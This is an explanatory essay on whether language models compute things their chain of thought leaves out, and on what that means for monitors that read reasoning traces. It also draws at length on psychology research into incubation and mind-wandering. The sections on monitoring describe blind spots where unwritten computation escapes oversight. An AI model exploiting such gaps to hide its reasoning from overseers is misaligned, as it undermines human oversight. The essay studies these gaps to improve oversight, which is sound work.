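# Undirected internal computation in AI systems and the limits of chain-of-thought monitoring

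## What a chain of thought records and what it leaves out

A chain of thought is the text that a large language model writes before it answers a question or takes an action. It may contain a calculation, a plan, a comparison of options or a correction of an earlier mistake. AI developers read this text, mostly with automated tools, to check whether a model is cheating on its task or working towards something its users would not want. This works only to the extent that the text reflects the computation behind the model's behaviour, which it does imperfectly. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a position paper by researchers from several leading developers and institutes, calls these traces "incomplete representations" of the reasoning process but defends reading them as one safety layer among several.

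The text omits some of the work on the task, and it might also omit computation that has nothing to do with the task. People's minds wander while they read or drive, and they sometimes think of a solution after putting a problem aside. Computation of this kind, which no current task requires, is *undirected*. Whether language models do anything similar, and whether an overseer could tell, depends first on how the models produce text.

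### From text to activations and back

*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026), a philosophical paper about which parts of an AI system might count as a mind, describes how a language model processes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and a second part combines and enriches the information at the current position. The model uses the vector from the top layer to assign a probability to every token in the vocabulary, and a sampling step picks one of them.

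A forward pass is one run of the input through all the layers, ending in one new token. The software adds the token to the text and starts the next pass, so an answer of 500 tokens takes 500 passes.

The numbers a network computes during a pass are called its activations, or hidden states. Activations depend on the text the model is processing, whereas the model's weights are fixed by training and stay the same from one conversation to the next. Researchers can partly decode activations because particular directions in the space of possible activations correspond to recognisable content. For example, when a model processes the words "Michael Jordan plays", its activations represent basketball before that word appears in the text.

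Some activations outlast the pass that produced them. At every layer, the attention part computes two further vectors for each token, a key that indexes the kind of information there and a value that holds it. The server stores both, and later tokens read them. In Llama 3 70B, an 80-layer model that Beckmann and Butlin call at least 20 times smaller than frontier systems, the prediction at token 101 draws on 64,000 separate links to earlier positions, each carrying 128 numbers. So a model in mid-sentence can use much more than the words so far. But the same model could recompute nearly all of what is stored. When a conversation moves to another server, that server usually rebuilds the store by running the transcript through the model again, with nearly identical results.

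### Why writing adds steps

A model has a fixed number of layers, so a forward pass has room for a fixed number of consecutive operations, however hard the question. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) states that in a model with L layers, information travels at most L steps within one pass. A longer prompt lets the model do more operations in parallel, but not more in sequence.

A sum with five steps shows the difference. Start from 47 and add 38, 25, 16, 31 and 12 in turn, reversing the digits of each total before going on:

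- 47 + 38 = 85, reversed 58
- 58 + 25 = 83, reversed 38
- 38 + 16 = 54, reversed 45
- 45 + 31 = 76, reversed 67
- 67 + 12 = 79, reversed 97

(The reversals are there for a reason. Anyone can split a plain sum into pairs and add the pairs at the same time, so six numbers need only three rounds. Here nobody can usefully add the 25 to the 16 in advance.)

Suppose a toy model has three layers, each able to do one line of this sum. The counts are only illustrative, since real models have dozens of layers and a layer does not correspond to one human-sized step. If the user demands an immediate answer, the toy model reaches 45 in its third layer and then has to produce a token with two lines of the sum still undone.

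Suppose the model outputs a dot. The next pass starts again at the first layer. It can read stored activations from earlier positions, but the attention part of each layer reads only what the layer below produced there, and there is no layer above the third to read the 45. The model can redo the first three lines, but it will never reach the fourth, no matter how many times it repeats this. If it writes "58" instead, the number enters the next pass at the first layer, with all three layers still ahead of it. Each pass now needs to do only one line, and five written results lead to 97. Korbak and colleagues describe the chain of thought as working memory because it is the only route by which information gets from later layers back to earlier ones.

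Theorists have proved general versions of both halves of the example. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (2023) shows, given a standard assumption of complexity theory, that a model with a fixed number of layers and realistic limits on its width and numerical precision cannot directly evaluate arithmetic expressions of every length. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that T written steps are enough to solve any problem that a logic circuit with T gates can solve. These theorems concern problems that grow without limit, so they don't rule out an 80-layer model computing a five-step sum in one pass. Only measurement can show how much a current model can compute in one pass.

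Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model…*, reported that OpenAI's Astra sends its data through some of its layers several times before producing a token. Such a design increases opaque serial depth, the term Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) use in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* for the longest run of computation without a readable step.

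### Reasoning models, monitors and agents

Early users found that models did better when prompted to think step by step. Developers now train reasoning models to write at length before they answer or act. According to Korbak and colleagues, the reinforcement learning stage of this training typically rewards the final result and leaves the written trace ungraded. The trace is worth reading because a model gains nothing directly by making it look innocent, but nothing in this stage rewards a complete or even legible trace either. Legibility comes mostly from the earlier stage, in which the model picked up the ordinary meanings of words by learning to predict human writing.

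A monitor is an automated system, often a second language model, that reads the trace along with other information and flags anything that looks suspicious. The developer can then block the action, substitute a safer one or pass the case to a person. The evaluation group METR notes in *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) that AI companies, outside organisations and governments already use AI models as monitors.

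Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, distinguish four levels of access an observer might have: the activations, the raw trace, a processed version such as a provider's summary, and the explanation on the user's screen. Each step away from the activations can lose information. A summary may drop the hesitations and reversals that would have helped a monitor judge how shaky a conclusion was.

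An agent is a model plus a program that calls it again and again. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the program behind Codex, OpenAI's agent for writing software:

1. The program assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it to the model.
2. The model returns either a final message or a request to use a tool, for example to list the files in a folder.
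3. If it is a tool request, the program runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and calls the model again.
4. When a final message arrives, the loop stops and control goes back to the user.

One user request can trigger hundreds of these calls. The model's earlier reasoning is sent with the rest of the history, but the user's computer stores it only as a short readable summary and an encrypted block that OpenAI's server can decrypt. A Codex customer can therefore read only the summary, while OpenAI can in principle read the raw reasoning.

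An ordinary model computes nothing between two calls. Codex sends the whole history each time because the model keeps no running state of its own from one request to the next. Shanahan (2025), in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, points out that the computation can pause after any token, for any length of time, without affecting what the model eventually writes. The hardware may serve another user in the meantime. Any activations the server keeps sit in memory like a file on a disk. Shanahan contrasts this with a sleeping person, whose brain is full of electrical activity.

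Gwern, in *LLM Daydreaming*, makes a similar comparison with the brain's default mode network, a set of regions that become active when a person is not concentrating on anything, and observes that language models have no counterpart. They run only when something calls them with a prompt. Any "idle thought" therefore needs a program to call the model, such as a timer, a scheduled job, or a loop that sends a new prompt as soon as the last reply is finished. This helps an overseer, because the program's operator decides when and how much idle computation happens and can log every call. But the log contains only prompts and outputs, so it leaves out any computation inside the forward passes that the model did not write down.

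### Faithfulness, coverage and monitorability

Three properties decide how much a trace is worth to an overseer, and they come apart more easily than one might expect.

*Faithfulness* is how far the written reasoning matches the computation that produced the behaviour. Li and colleagues set a demanding standard, which requires that the model's activations encode the content of a written step and that this encoding help cause the output. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, argue that nobody can measure faithfulness directly, because nobody can yet read a network's internal computation as a process of reasoning. Researchers therefore use substitutes. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026), for example, treats a trace as faithful to the extent that it helps an observer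 predict the model's answers to similar questions. This test is sensible, but a trace could pass it by summarising the model's habits well while still misdescribing the mechanism.

*Coverage* is the share of behaviour-relevant computation that appears in the trace. The term comes from Emmons and colleagues, who use it more narrowly. They ask whether a person with the user's expertise could get from the trace to the final output without adding any non-trivial step, and they score the result from 0 to 4.

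*Monitorability* is how well an observer can detect a given property of the model's behaviour from the available evidence. It depends on the observer as well as the model. Li and colleagues call a behaviour monitorable for a class of monitors only if such a monitor beats a simple baseline on cases it has not seen. The baseline matters because a monitor that approves everything is right 95% of the time when 95% of actions are harmless.

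Suppose a company's agent chooses supplier A from a list of three. The trace gives two considerations, that A is 12% cheaper and that it delivers two days sooner, and both influenced the choice. A's position at the top of the list also influenced it, but the trace doesn't mention this. The trace is faithful, because everything in it is true of the computation, but it is incomplete and so has poor coverage. (Usage varies. Li and colleagues count incompleteness as a form of unfaithfulness, but separating the two makes it easier to say what went wrong.) A monitor can correctly conclude from this trace that price mattered, but it can't tell whether list order did unless it can shuffle the suppliers and run the agent again.

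The same trace would score very well on the scale used by Emmons and colleagues. Price and delivery time are enough to justify choosing A, so a reader can follow the argument without filling any gap. Their measure is suited to checking whether models write down the reasoning that a hard task requires. By design, it does not detect computation that affects the result but isn't required by the task. Undirected computation is always of this kind, so only the wider sense of coverage can capture it.

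### Directed or undirected, written or unwritten

A model's computation is *directed* if a current task requires it, and *undirected* if it is unrelated to the current task or if there is no task. It is also either *written*, if the model expresses it in its trace, or *unwritten*, if it stays in the activations.

| | Written | Unwritten |
|---|---|---|
| **Directed** | The intermediate results 58, 38, 45 and 67 in the sum | Settling on a rhyme before starting the line that will end with it |
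| **Undirected** | A timer calls an agent that has no task, and the agent fills its trace with remarks about lighthouses | A model translates an invoice while its activations also work on a chess position from earlier in the conversation |

The chess position is invented, but the rhyme is a real case that Beckmann and Butlin describe. Given a line of verse ending in "grab it", Anthropic's model Claude produced a second line ending in "rabbit", and its activations already represented "rabbit" before the first word of that line.

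Whether computation counts as directed depends on the prompt. If the user tells the model to think about chess while it translates, chess is part of the task, so thinking about it is directed. *Unified Mind Model* (2025), a work on agent design, makes a related distinction between goal-directed and spontaneous thought, and classes daydreaming and mind-wandering as spontaneous. Some cases will remain unclear, such as a prompt that tells an agent to spend its time as it pleases, which is arguably a kind of task.

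"Written" refers to whatever the model puts in its trace, regardless of who can see it. For example, the encrypted reasoning on a Codex user's computer counts as written, even though the user cannot read it.

Computation that is both undirected and unwritten is the hardest of the four to establish. With directed computation, the task provides evidence. If a model answers 97 at once, with no steps on the page, then the network either computed the result or recalled it, and an investigator can tell which by changing the numbers. When undirected computation is written in a trace, anyone with access can read it. In the chess example, an investigator has no text to read and no right answer to check, only the activations. Finding chess in them proves little, because attention routinely carries material forward from earlier in a conversation. The investigator would have to show that the network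 was working on the position and not merely holding it. To show that this mattered to an overseer, the investigator would also have to show that it changed the translation or whatever the model did next.

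## Incubation experiments on unreported problem solving

Psychologists have faced much the same difficulty in studying people. Someone gives up on a problem, does something else for a while without mentioning the problem, then comes back and solves it. The psychologist has to work out whether the person reasoned about it during the break, without a record of any such reasoning.

Famous cases made the question popular. Kekulé said he found the ring structure of benzene in a dream, and Poincaré and Einstein told similar stories. These stories are poor evidence because nobody counted the times these scientists put a problem aside and no solution came. A diary study provides better evidence. In *When the Muses Strike*, Gable, Hopper and Schooler (2019) had professional physicists and writers report their most creative idea of each day. About a fifth of these ideas came while the person was doing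 something other than work and thinking about something unrelated to the idea. Ideas came at a higher rate in that state than at other times only if people spent less than a fifth of the day in it.

Psychologists use *incubation* to mean better performance on an unsolved problem after time spent away from it. The term covers any such improvement, whether or not hidden work on the problem caused it.

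### The standard design

In the standard experiment, everyone first works on a problem for a few minutes. One group then takes a break before returning to the problem, while the other keeps working. Both groups should get the same total working time (say, four minutes straight for one group, and two minutes before and two after the break for the other), because otherwise the extra minutes could account for any gain. The experimenter also decides whether people spend the break sitting quietly, doing something easy, or doing something that takes all their attention.

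Some of the problems have a single right answer and test what psychologists call convergent thinking. In the Compound Remote Associates Test, a person sees three words, such as "cottage", "Swiss" and "cake", and looks for a fourth that goes with all of them ("cheese"). Other problems are open-ended and test divergent thinking. In the Unusual Uses Task, people list as many uncommon uses as they can for an everyday object such as a brick, and the experimenter scores the answers for rarity or imagination.

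In one variant, the break begins as soon as people have read the problem, before they attempt it. This timing matters a lot for explaining the results.

### How much a break helps

*Does incubation enhance problem solving?* (Sio and Ormerod, 2009) pooled 117 studies and found that breaks improved performance by an average of 0.32 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a typical person who took a break did better than about 63 in 100 of those who did not. Divergent tasks benefited more than linguistic puzzles, with an average effect of 0.65, which corresponds to about 74 in 100. People gained more from a break filled with an undemanding task than from one filled with a demanding task or plain rest.

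A later meta-analysis, *Exploration of impact of incubation on creativity*, found a similar average effect for creative tasks, 0.39, based on 195 effects from 52 studies. The true average probably lies between 0.25 and 0.53. The effect depended on whether people had received helpful, irrelevant or misleading cues.

Breaks help on average, at least in the reported studies. The averages don't show what happens during a break, and it is unclear why easy tasks help more than rest. If people only needed to recover, sitting quietly should have worked at least as well.

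### Easy tasks and wandering minds

Baird, Smallwood and colleagues (2012), in *Inspired by Distraction*, proposed that mind-wandering explains the advantage. People's attention drifts more during easy tasks than hard ones, and the drifting might be what helps. They gave 145 students two everyday objects, with two minutes to list unusual uses for each, and then split them into four groups of about 36:

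- The *undemanding* group spent 12 minutes watching digits appear one at a time. Now and then a digit was coloured, and they had to judge whether it was odd or even.
- The *demanding* group watched the same kind of display, but now and then a coloured question mark appeared and they had to judge the digit before it. This forced them to keep every digit in mind.
- The *rest* group sat quietly for 12 minutes.
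- The *no-break* group went straight on.

Everyone then listed uses for four objects, the original two and two new ones. The students in the break groups learned only after the break that they would do the task again.

The undemanding-task group improved more than each of the other three groups on the repeated objects, but the groups did not differ significantly on the new objects. If the easy task had merely refreshed people or put them in a more creative frame of mind, they should have done better on the new objects as well.

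Baird and colleagues also gave questionnaires after the break. The undemanding group reported more mind-wandering than the demanding group (2.47 against 2.15 on a five-point scale), but the groups reported thinking about the creativity task equally often. The researchers concluded that unrelated thoughts probably helped and that deliberate thinking about the problem did not account for the gain.

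The resting group is a problem for this conclusion. Its mind-wandering score of 2.35 did not differ significantly from the undemanding group's, yet it showed no benefit from the break. Baird and colleagues reply that the score is hard to interpret because a resting person has no task to wander from. That seems fair, but the argument then depends on two groups that differed by a third of a point in mind-wandering and also differed in how much they had to hold in memory.

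Later experiments did not support the idea. Murray, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *What Are the Benefits of Mind Wandering to Creativity?*, ran two online studies with 443 people in the final samples. In the first, participants did the digit task before they had seen any creativity problem, so there was nothing to incubate. In the second, participants first spent two minutes thinking of uses for a marble or a balloon, then did an easy or a hard digit task for 12 minutes, and then worked on the same object and a new one. The hard version was harder than Baird's because participants had to answer questions about the digit two places back. Murray and colleagues also replaced the questionnaire with thought probes, in which people are interrupted and asked what they were just thinking about.

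People in the easy condition reported that their minds had wandered from the digits at 44% of probes, compared with 13% in the hard condition. Yet the two groups' creativity ratings on the repeated object were almost identical, at 2.48 and 2.51 on a five-point scale. People whose minds wandered more did not improve more.

This study differs from Baird's in ways that could matter. Raters judged how creative each answer was, whereas Baird and colleagues counted statistically rare answers. Murray and colleagues also told people in advance that they would do the creativity task again. They had no group that worked without a break, so their result is evidence against mind-wandering as the cause of incubation but doesn't show whether the break itself helped.

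Other studies of the link had similar results. Smeekens and Kane (2016), whose experiments Murray and colleagues review, found no relation between mind-wandering during the break and later divergent thinking. Steindorf, Hammerton and Rummel (2021), in *Mind Wandering Outside the Box*, also found none after a 12-minute easy task. *The Role of Mind Wandering During Incubation* (2025) tested 85 people on divergent and convergent problems, with repeated and new items. Mind-wandering had no observable effect on divergent thinking and only a limited positive effect on easy convergent problems.

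The recent evidence is mixed. *Mind wandering during creative incubation predicts increases in creative performance* (McDaniel, Habibi and Kaplan, 2025), a preregistered study, found that people whose minds wandered more during the break improved more on a writing task. This is a correlation between people, so it might reflect some other difference between them. But a writing task may also be better suited to detecting an effect than listing uses for a balloon.

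Murray and colleagues suspect that the category of mind-wandering is too broad. It includes someone who spends the break worrying about an exam, even though that person is as focused on one thing as someone working on a puzzle. They also think that 12 minutes may be far too short, and that people might need days or weeks, and a problem they care about, before mind-wandering helps. Both ideas are worth testing, but for now the best-known result has failed to replicate with a stronger manipulation and larger groups, so it can't support the claim that undirected thought solves problems.

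### Choosing after a distraction

In the 2000s, Dijksterhuis made the bolder claim that people have an unconscious form of thought with far greater capacity than conscious thought. If so, they would make better complex decisions by taking in the facts and then doing something else before choosing. News outlets reported this as advice to sleep on big decisions.

In the experiments behind the claim, people read many facts about several cars, flats or possible roommates. Some then spent a few minutes thinking about which to choose, while others did an unrelated task. The distracted group sometimes chose better. Across six experiments by supporters of the theory, 62% of distracted participants chose the best option, compared with 31% of those who deliberated.

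Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues (2015), in *On making the right choice*, tried to reproduce this with 399 students. Supporters had argued that failed replications used the wrong conditions, and had published a meta-analysis listing the conditions that made the effect strongest, so the team used those conditions. Each student saw 48 facts about four options, one at a time. The best option had nine desirable properties out of twelve, two others had six, and the worst had three. Every student chose once after deliberating and once, from a different set of options, after three minutes of word-search puzzles.

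Students chose the best option 61.9% of the time after being distracted by puzzles and 58.2% of the time after deliberating, a difference well within chance. If the effect had been as large as the supporters' meta-analysis estimated (about 0.22 standard deviations), the experiment would have had a 99.7% chance of detecting it. Students did about as well after distraction as participants in the six earlier experiments, but their success rate after deliberating was 58%, compared with 31% in the earlier experiments. The materials differed, so this comparison is limited evidence, but it suggests that the original advantage came more from unusually poor deliberation than from any special benefit of distraction.

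Nieuwenstein and colleagues also collected 61 published effects from experiments of this type. Of these, 45 were not statistically significant, 12 favoured distraction and 4 favoured deliberation. The average effect was 0.15 in favour of distraction. However, the significant results for distraction all came from relatively imprecise studies, mostly small ones, and few equally imprecise studies found large effects in the other direction. Journals and researchers would produce this pattern if they tended to leave small studies with unwelcome results unpublished. After a standard correction for the missing studies, the average fell to 0.018, which is indistinguishable from zero. The correction relies on guesses about unseen studies, but the large experiment supports the same conclusion without it. *A critical review and meta-analysis of the unconscious thought effect* (2015), a separate analysis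 of doctors' and students' diagnoses, also found no significant benefit from distraction.

Nieuwenstein and colleagues suggest that people choose equally well with or without deliberation because they make up their minds while reading the facts. If they are right, the distracted group later remembers its choice, and the deliberating group looks for reasons to support one it has already made. Deliberation times are consistent with this explanation. Students who could deliberate for as long as they liked took 23 seconds on average, and those who had to wait three minutes said they had needed only 37. A group that chose immediately after the last fact would test the explanation directly, because it should do as well as the other two, but the large replication had no such group.

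This null result removes the main evidence for powerful unconscious decision-making. It does not rule out incubation, because people in these choice experiments never got stuck on a problem before the break. Nieuwenstein and colleagues also excluded 13 studies of distraction and creativity, so their result does not extend to those.

### Sleep and sudden insight

Sleep is an attractive test of undirected problem solving because a sleeping person is unlikely to be working through a puzzle on purpose. Wagner and colleagues found that more than twice as many people discovered a hidden rule after a night's sleep as after the same amount of time awake. Later studies have tried to identify which stage of sleep is responsible, but their results are confusing.

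Lacaux and colleagues let people nap during a number task with a hidden shortcut. Of those who reached only N1, the lightest stage of sleep, 83% found the shortcut, compared with 30% of those who stayed awake and 14% of those who went on to N2, a deeper stage. Löwe, Petzka and colleagues (2025), in *N2 sleep promotes the occurrence of 'aha' moments*, used the same nap procedure with a different task and found nearly the reverse. Their participants judged the direction of moving dots, which was often hard to see. Late in the first session, the colour of the dots began to indicate the right answer, but nobody told the participants. Of the 68 people analysed, those who reached N2 during the 20-minute nap that followed were more likely to discover the colour rule afterwards, but those who reached only N1 were not.

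The difference in tasks might explain the contradiction, but both studies grouped people by how deeply they happened to sleep, which experimenters cannot randomly assign. People who fall asleep quickly in a laboratory may differ from those who lie awake. Participants in the dot study also did another 500 trials after waking, with the colour rule in force throughout. A nap could have made them better at noticing the rule during those trials, even if the sleeping brain had not worked on it. One such mechanism that Löwe and colleagues consider is that sleep broadly weakens connections between brain cells, leaving a "cleaner slate" for learning.

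Bieth, Decat and colleagues (2026), in *REM sleep favors the restructuring of problem-related semantic associations*, avoided part of this difficulty by measuring the supposed mechanism separately from success. They asked 111 people to solve a riddle about how Zoe could throw a stone that lands in the sky. The answer is that she is playing hopscotch, and in France the last part of the hopscotch diagram is called the sky. Before and after a 90-minute interval, participants rated how closely related the words were in each of 190 pairs connected with the riddle. Bieth and colleagues used these ratings to map each person's associations. During the interval, some people napped and others worked on a 1,000-piece jigsaw.

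In people who reached REM sleep, the stage known for vivid dreams, remote ideas moved closer together, compared with people who stayed awake. Theories of REM sleep had predicted these shifts, which were small and did not lead to more solutions. Among those who had not solved the riddle earlier, 4 of 20 solved it after staying awake, 1 of 20 after sleep without REM, and 5 of 44 after sleep with REM. With only ten solvers, the study could have missed a real benefit. Still, the shifts were relevant to the problem, and an investigator who had measured only them might have mistaken them for progress.

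### Six explanations for one gain

Suppose a woman is stuck trying to find one word that goes with "cottage", "Swiss" and "cake". She keeps thinking of "chocolate", which doesn't go with "cottage". She sorts digits for ten minutes, looks at the three words again and writes "cheese". There are at least six possible explanations for this.

She may have done *unconscious work*, with some process testing candidate words while her attention was on the digits. Or reading the three words may have made everything she associates with them a little easier to recall, with all three adding to the boost for "cheese". Psychologists call this *spreading activation*, and it needs no search or goal. She may have *forgotten the wrong approach*, so that "chocolate" stopped distracting her. She may have *noticed a useful cue*, such as somebody's sandwich, or *recovered from fatigue*. Or she may have found the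 digits dull and thought about the puzzle in between, which is *covert conscious work*.

These accounts make different predictions, and experimenters can test them with different controls.

| Explanation | Prediction | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Unconscious work | A break helps even before any serious attempt, and helps only with the problem left pending | Start the break as soon as people have read the problem |
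| Spreading activation | Related ideas become more accessible, even in people who never find the answer; remote answers benefit most | Measure associations separately from solutions; compare easy and hard problems |
| Forgetting a wrong approach | A break helps mainly people who had gone astray | Give misleading hints to one group only |
| Noticing useful cues | The gain depends on what people encounter during the break | Plant a relevant cue in one group's break |
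| Recovery from fatigue | New problems benefit too, and rest works at least as well as a task | Add new problems and a resting group |
| Covert conscious work | People who think about the problem more gain more, and their work on the break task suffers | Don't announce the return; use thought probes; compare break-task scores with those of people who have no problem pending |

Fatigue is the explanation that fits the evidence least well. It can't easily explain why undemanding tasks help more than rest in Sio and Ormerod's analysis, or why the gain in Baird and colleagues' experiment did not carry over to new objects.

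Forgetting is the better-supported explanation. Vul and Pashler reported in 2007 that breaks helped only after people had been misdirected, and the later meta-analysis found that the benefit depends on the type of cue. But forgetting can't explain a gain when the break comes before the first attempt, since there is no wrong approach yet to forget. Dijksterhuis and a colleague reported more creative solutions after such immediate breaks. Given the replication problems with the choice experiments, a large replication would be more informative than another small positive result.

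Covert conscious work is harder to exclude than it looks. Baird and colleagues relied on people's memory of the previous 12 minutes. In the second study by Murray and colleagues, people reported thinking about the creativity task about 12% of the time when probed during the easy digit task and 4% during the hard one. So easy tasks leave more room for deliberate work on the problem, at least when people know they will return to it. In the first study, though, people who reported such thoughts did no better than those who didn't, so the extra thinking may not have helped much. *The Role of Mind Wandering During Incubation* links the benefits of the break to focused reflection, especially in people who kept their attention from drifting.

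*The Eyes as a Mirror of the Unconscious* (2026) argues that solving an insight problem involves a covert, analytic and goal-directed search. It cites an experiment in which the most effective break task was one that held people's attention but left some mental resources free. Unconscious work would produce this result, but so would covert conscious work, because people could use the spare resources for either. To tell the two apart, defenders of unconscious work need to know whether people thought about the problem during the break, and whether they did worse on the break task when they had a problem to return to.

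Unconscious work and spreading activation are the hardest two explanations to tell apart. Both happen without the person's knowledge, and both help with the old problem but not with unrelated new ones. Sio, Monaghan and Ormerod (2012), in *Sleep on it, but only if it is difficult*, tested spreading activation's prediction that sleep should help most with problems that require a broad search of memory. They found a benefit only for difficult problems, which fits the prediction, but an unconscious search would presumably also help more with hard problems. The riddle study by Bieth and colleagues comes closer to separating the two explanations, because its word ratings can reveal changed associations in people who never solve anything. However, changed associations are also compatible with an unconscious search that failed.

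More than one account may be right, since getting unstuck on a word puzzle and thinking of odd uses for a brick may have little in common. The logic also doesn't depend on the solver being a person. A simple program that looks for the highest point on a map by always stepping uphill can get stuck on a small hill. If an operator switches it off at noon and restarts it from a random position at one o'clock, it might reach the summit within minutes, even though it computed nothing during the pause. A gain after a silent interval therefore doesn't show that the system worked on the problem during the interval. The same is true of a language model that answers better after meaningless filler text, even though its network does run while it processes the filler. To show that such work took place, an investigator has to measure what the system does during the interval, or interfere with that activity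 and check whether the gain shrinks.

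## What people can report of their own thoughts

The obvious way to measure what people think about during an interval is to ask them. Psychologists have done this for decades in research on mind-wandering, meaning thought that has drifted from the current task or arises without one. They have found that people can usually say what was on their minds when interrupted, but often don't notice on their own that their attention has drifted. People also give confident explanations of their own behaviour that turn out to be wrong.

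### Probes, button presses and indirect signs

Thought probes, like those in the incubation experiments by Murray and colleagues, interrupt people at unpredictable moments. *Absence without leave or leave without absence* describes a typical laboratory version. Participants did 225 trials of the Sustained Attention to Response Task, in which they press a key for every digit that appears except one. Twelve probes interrupted the task, 30 to 90 seconds apart. At each probe, participants chose one of four answers: they had been fully focused, their mind had been empty, they had been thinking about something else and knew it, or they had been doing so and had only just noticed. For the main analysis, the researchers counted every answer except the first as mind-wandering, including an empty mind.

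In the self-caught method, people press a button unprompted whenever they notice that their mind has wandered, so the method records only the episodes they notice.

Researchers also look for indirect signs of mind-wandering, such as misread words, missed key presses or erratic reaction times. A study by Cheyne and colleagues, listed in *The Relative Accuracy of Different Methods for Measuring Mind Wandering Subtypes*, analysed the key presses of 504 people for premature responses, omissions and variable timing. These signs don't depend on anyone's memory or honesty, but they are ambiguous, since people also respond late when they are tired or being careful. Researchers usually find out which signs indicate mind-wandering by comparing them with people's answers to probes, so the method still relies on self-report.

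In *A Wandering Mind Is an Unhappy Mind*, Killingsworth and Gilbert (2010) used thought probes outside the laboratory. They used an iPhone application to contact people at random moments during the day and ask how they felt on a scale from 0 to 100, what they were doing, and "Are you thinking about something other than what you're currently doing?" The 2,250 adults in the analysis answered yes 46.9% of the time. The figure was at least 30% for every activity except making love.

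People were also about 9 points less happy when their minds were wandering, though this depended heavily on the topic. Pleasant thoughts made no measurable difference, while neutral ones went with a drop of 7 points and unpleasant ones with a drop of 24. Killingsworth and Gilbert concluded from the order of events that mind-wandering was generally a cause of the unhappiness and not just a result. That is plausible, but they didn't randomly assign people to wander or concentrate, so the causal claim is less secure than their finding about how often minds wander.

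### Readers who did not notice

Reading is a good test of whether people notice their own lapses of attention, because most have reached the bottom of a page with no idea what was on it. Schooler, Reichle and Halpern (2004), in *Zoning out while reading*, had people read for 45 minutes and report whenever they caught themselves zoning out. They caught themselves about 5.4 times on average, according to results quoted by the psychologist Jeremy Dean in *How Much Do You ‘Zone Out’ While Reading?* When probed, readers were zoning out about 13% of the time. During these lapses, they reported thinking about school 27% of the time, fantasies 19%, themselves 11% and nothing at all 18%.

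In a later experiment, reported in *Eye Movements During Mindless Reading* (Reichle, Reineberg and Schooler, 2010), four undergraduates read all of Jane Austen's *Sense and Sensibility* in front of an eye tracker, over 12 to 15 one-hour sessions each. The students pressed a key whenever they caught themselves zoning out. Every two to four minutes, they also answered a prompt about whether they were zoning out at that moment. They caught themselves 22.5 times on average over the novel, and answered yes to 9.3% of the prompts.

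The students had instructions to press the key as soon as they noticed, so Reichle and colleagues count each yes to a prompt as an episode the reader had not noticed. This is an inference, because a reader might notice a daydream and enjoy it for a few more seconds before pressing the key. When researchers ask about awareness directly in laboratory studies, they find that people had already noticed about half of the episodes that probes pick up, according to an interview with the neuroscientist Kieran Fox, *Wandering along the spectrum of spontaneous thinking*. The share was 60% in *Mind Wandering in Chinese Daily Lives*, which used probes in everyday life. People were unaware of the rest until someone asked.

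Among the four readers of Austen, one pressed the key 36 times and answered yes to 4.5% of the prompts, while another pressed it only 8 times and answered yes to 13.5%. The key presses alone suggest that the first reader was much more distracted, but the prompts suggest the opposite. The first reader may have noticed each lapse quickly and returned to the book, which would have kept the episodes short and made a random prompt unlikely to coincide with one. A low count of self-reports can therefore mean either that someone rarely drifts or that they rarely notice drifting. Alcohol makes the count even less reliable. Reichle and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which drinking sharply reduced self-caught episodes relative to probe-caught ones.

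The eye tracker detected differences that the readers had not reported. During mindless reading, their eyes rested on words for longer, and word length and frequency had less effect on how long they looked. Some of these changes appeared in averages over the two minutes before the report. Four readers are too few to estimate the size of these effects precisely, but the pattern suggests that the eyes can keep moving along the lines while the reader processes the words much less.

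Awareness of mind-wandering also seems to matter for comprehension. *Mind wandering in reading* describes a study in which unnoticed mind-wandering predicted poorer understanding of a text, while noticed mind-wandering did not. The text appeared one word at a time, so readers who noticed a lapse could not go back and reread. Perhaps they let their minds wander only at unimportant points in the story. But the finding is a correlation, and a tired reader might both fail to notice lapses and understand less.

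The answers to probes may also be unreliable. *Mind wandering in text comprehension under dual-task conditions* argues that people have no direct access to how they have been allocating their attention, and have to infer it. On this account, a reader who gets a probe checks what is currently in mind, finds a detailed picture of the story and concludes that they were paying attention. Someone who knew the plot of *Sense and Sensibility* from a film could find such a picture in mind without having taken in the page, and so sincerely give the wrong answer.

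### What counts as wandering

Estimates of how often people's minds wander vary widely. *Eye-movement markers of mind wandering during reading* gives 20–40% of reading time, well above the 9% and 13% in the two reading experiments. *What's in a task?* gives a range of about 20% to 50% of waking life. Some of this variation comes from differences in the people and settings studied, and some from disagreement about what should count as mind wandering.

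Most researchers who study mind-wandering count *task-unrelated thought*, meaning thought about something other than what the person is doing. Others count *unintentional thought*, which excludes deliberate daydreaming. Christoff, Irving and colleagues (2016), in *Mind-wandering as spontaneous thought*, object that a thought's topic doesn't show how it arose or where it went next. They define mind-wandering as thought that moves relatively freely because no strong constraint holds it in place. A constraint may be deliberate, as when someone keeps bringing their attention back to a boring lecture, or automatic, as when a worry or a buzzing fly holds attention against the person's will. On this definition, rumination is not mind-wandering, because it keeps returning to the same theme.

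Suppose a student called Priya gets four thought probes in a day.

| What Priya was thinking | Task-unrelated | Unintentional | Freely moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the bus, with nothing to do, she drifts from a joke to a holiday to a dripping tap | No (no task) | Yes | Yes |
| In a lecture, she decides to plan Friday's dinner | Yes | No | No |
| In the same lecture, she can't stop going over a quarrel with her brother | Yes | Yes | No |
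| Later in the lecture, she drifts from a slide to a song to her old school | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The rate is 75% if we count task-unrelated thought and 50% if we count freely moving thought. Counting unintentional thought also gives 75%, but from a different set of moments. Only the drift from the slide to the song to the school meets all three definitions. Priya would probably have answered yes to Killingsworth and Gilbert's question all four times, since she would have said she was travelling when her phone prompted her for her activity on the bus.

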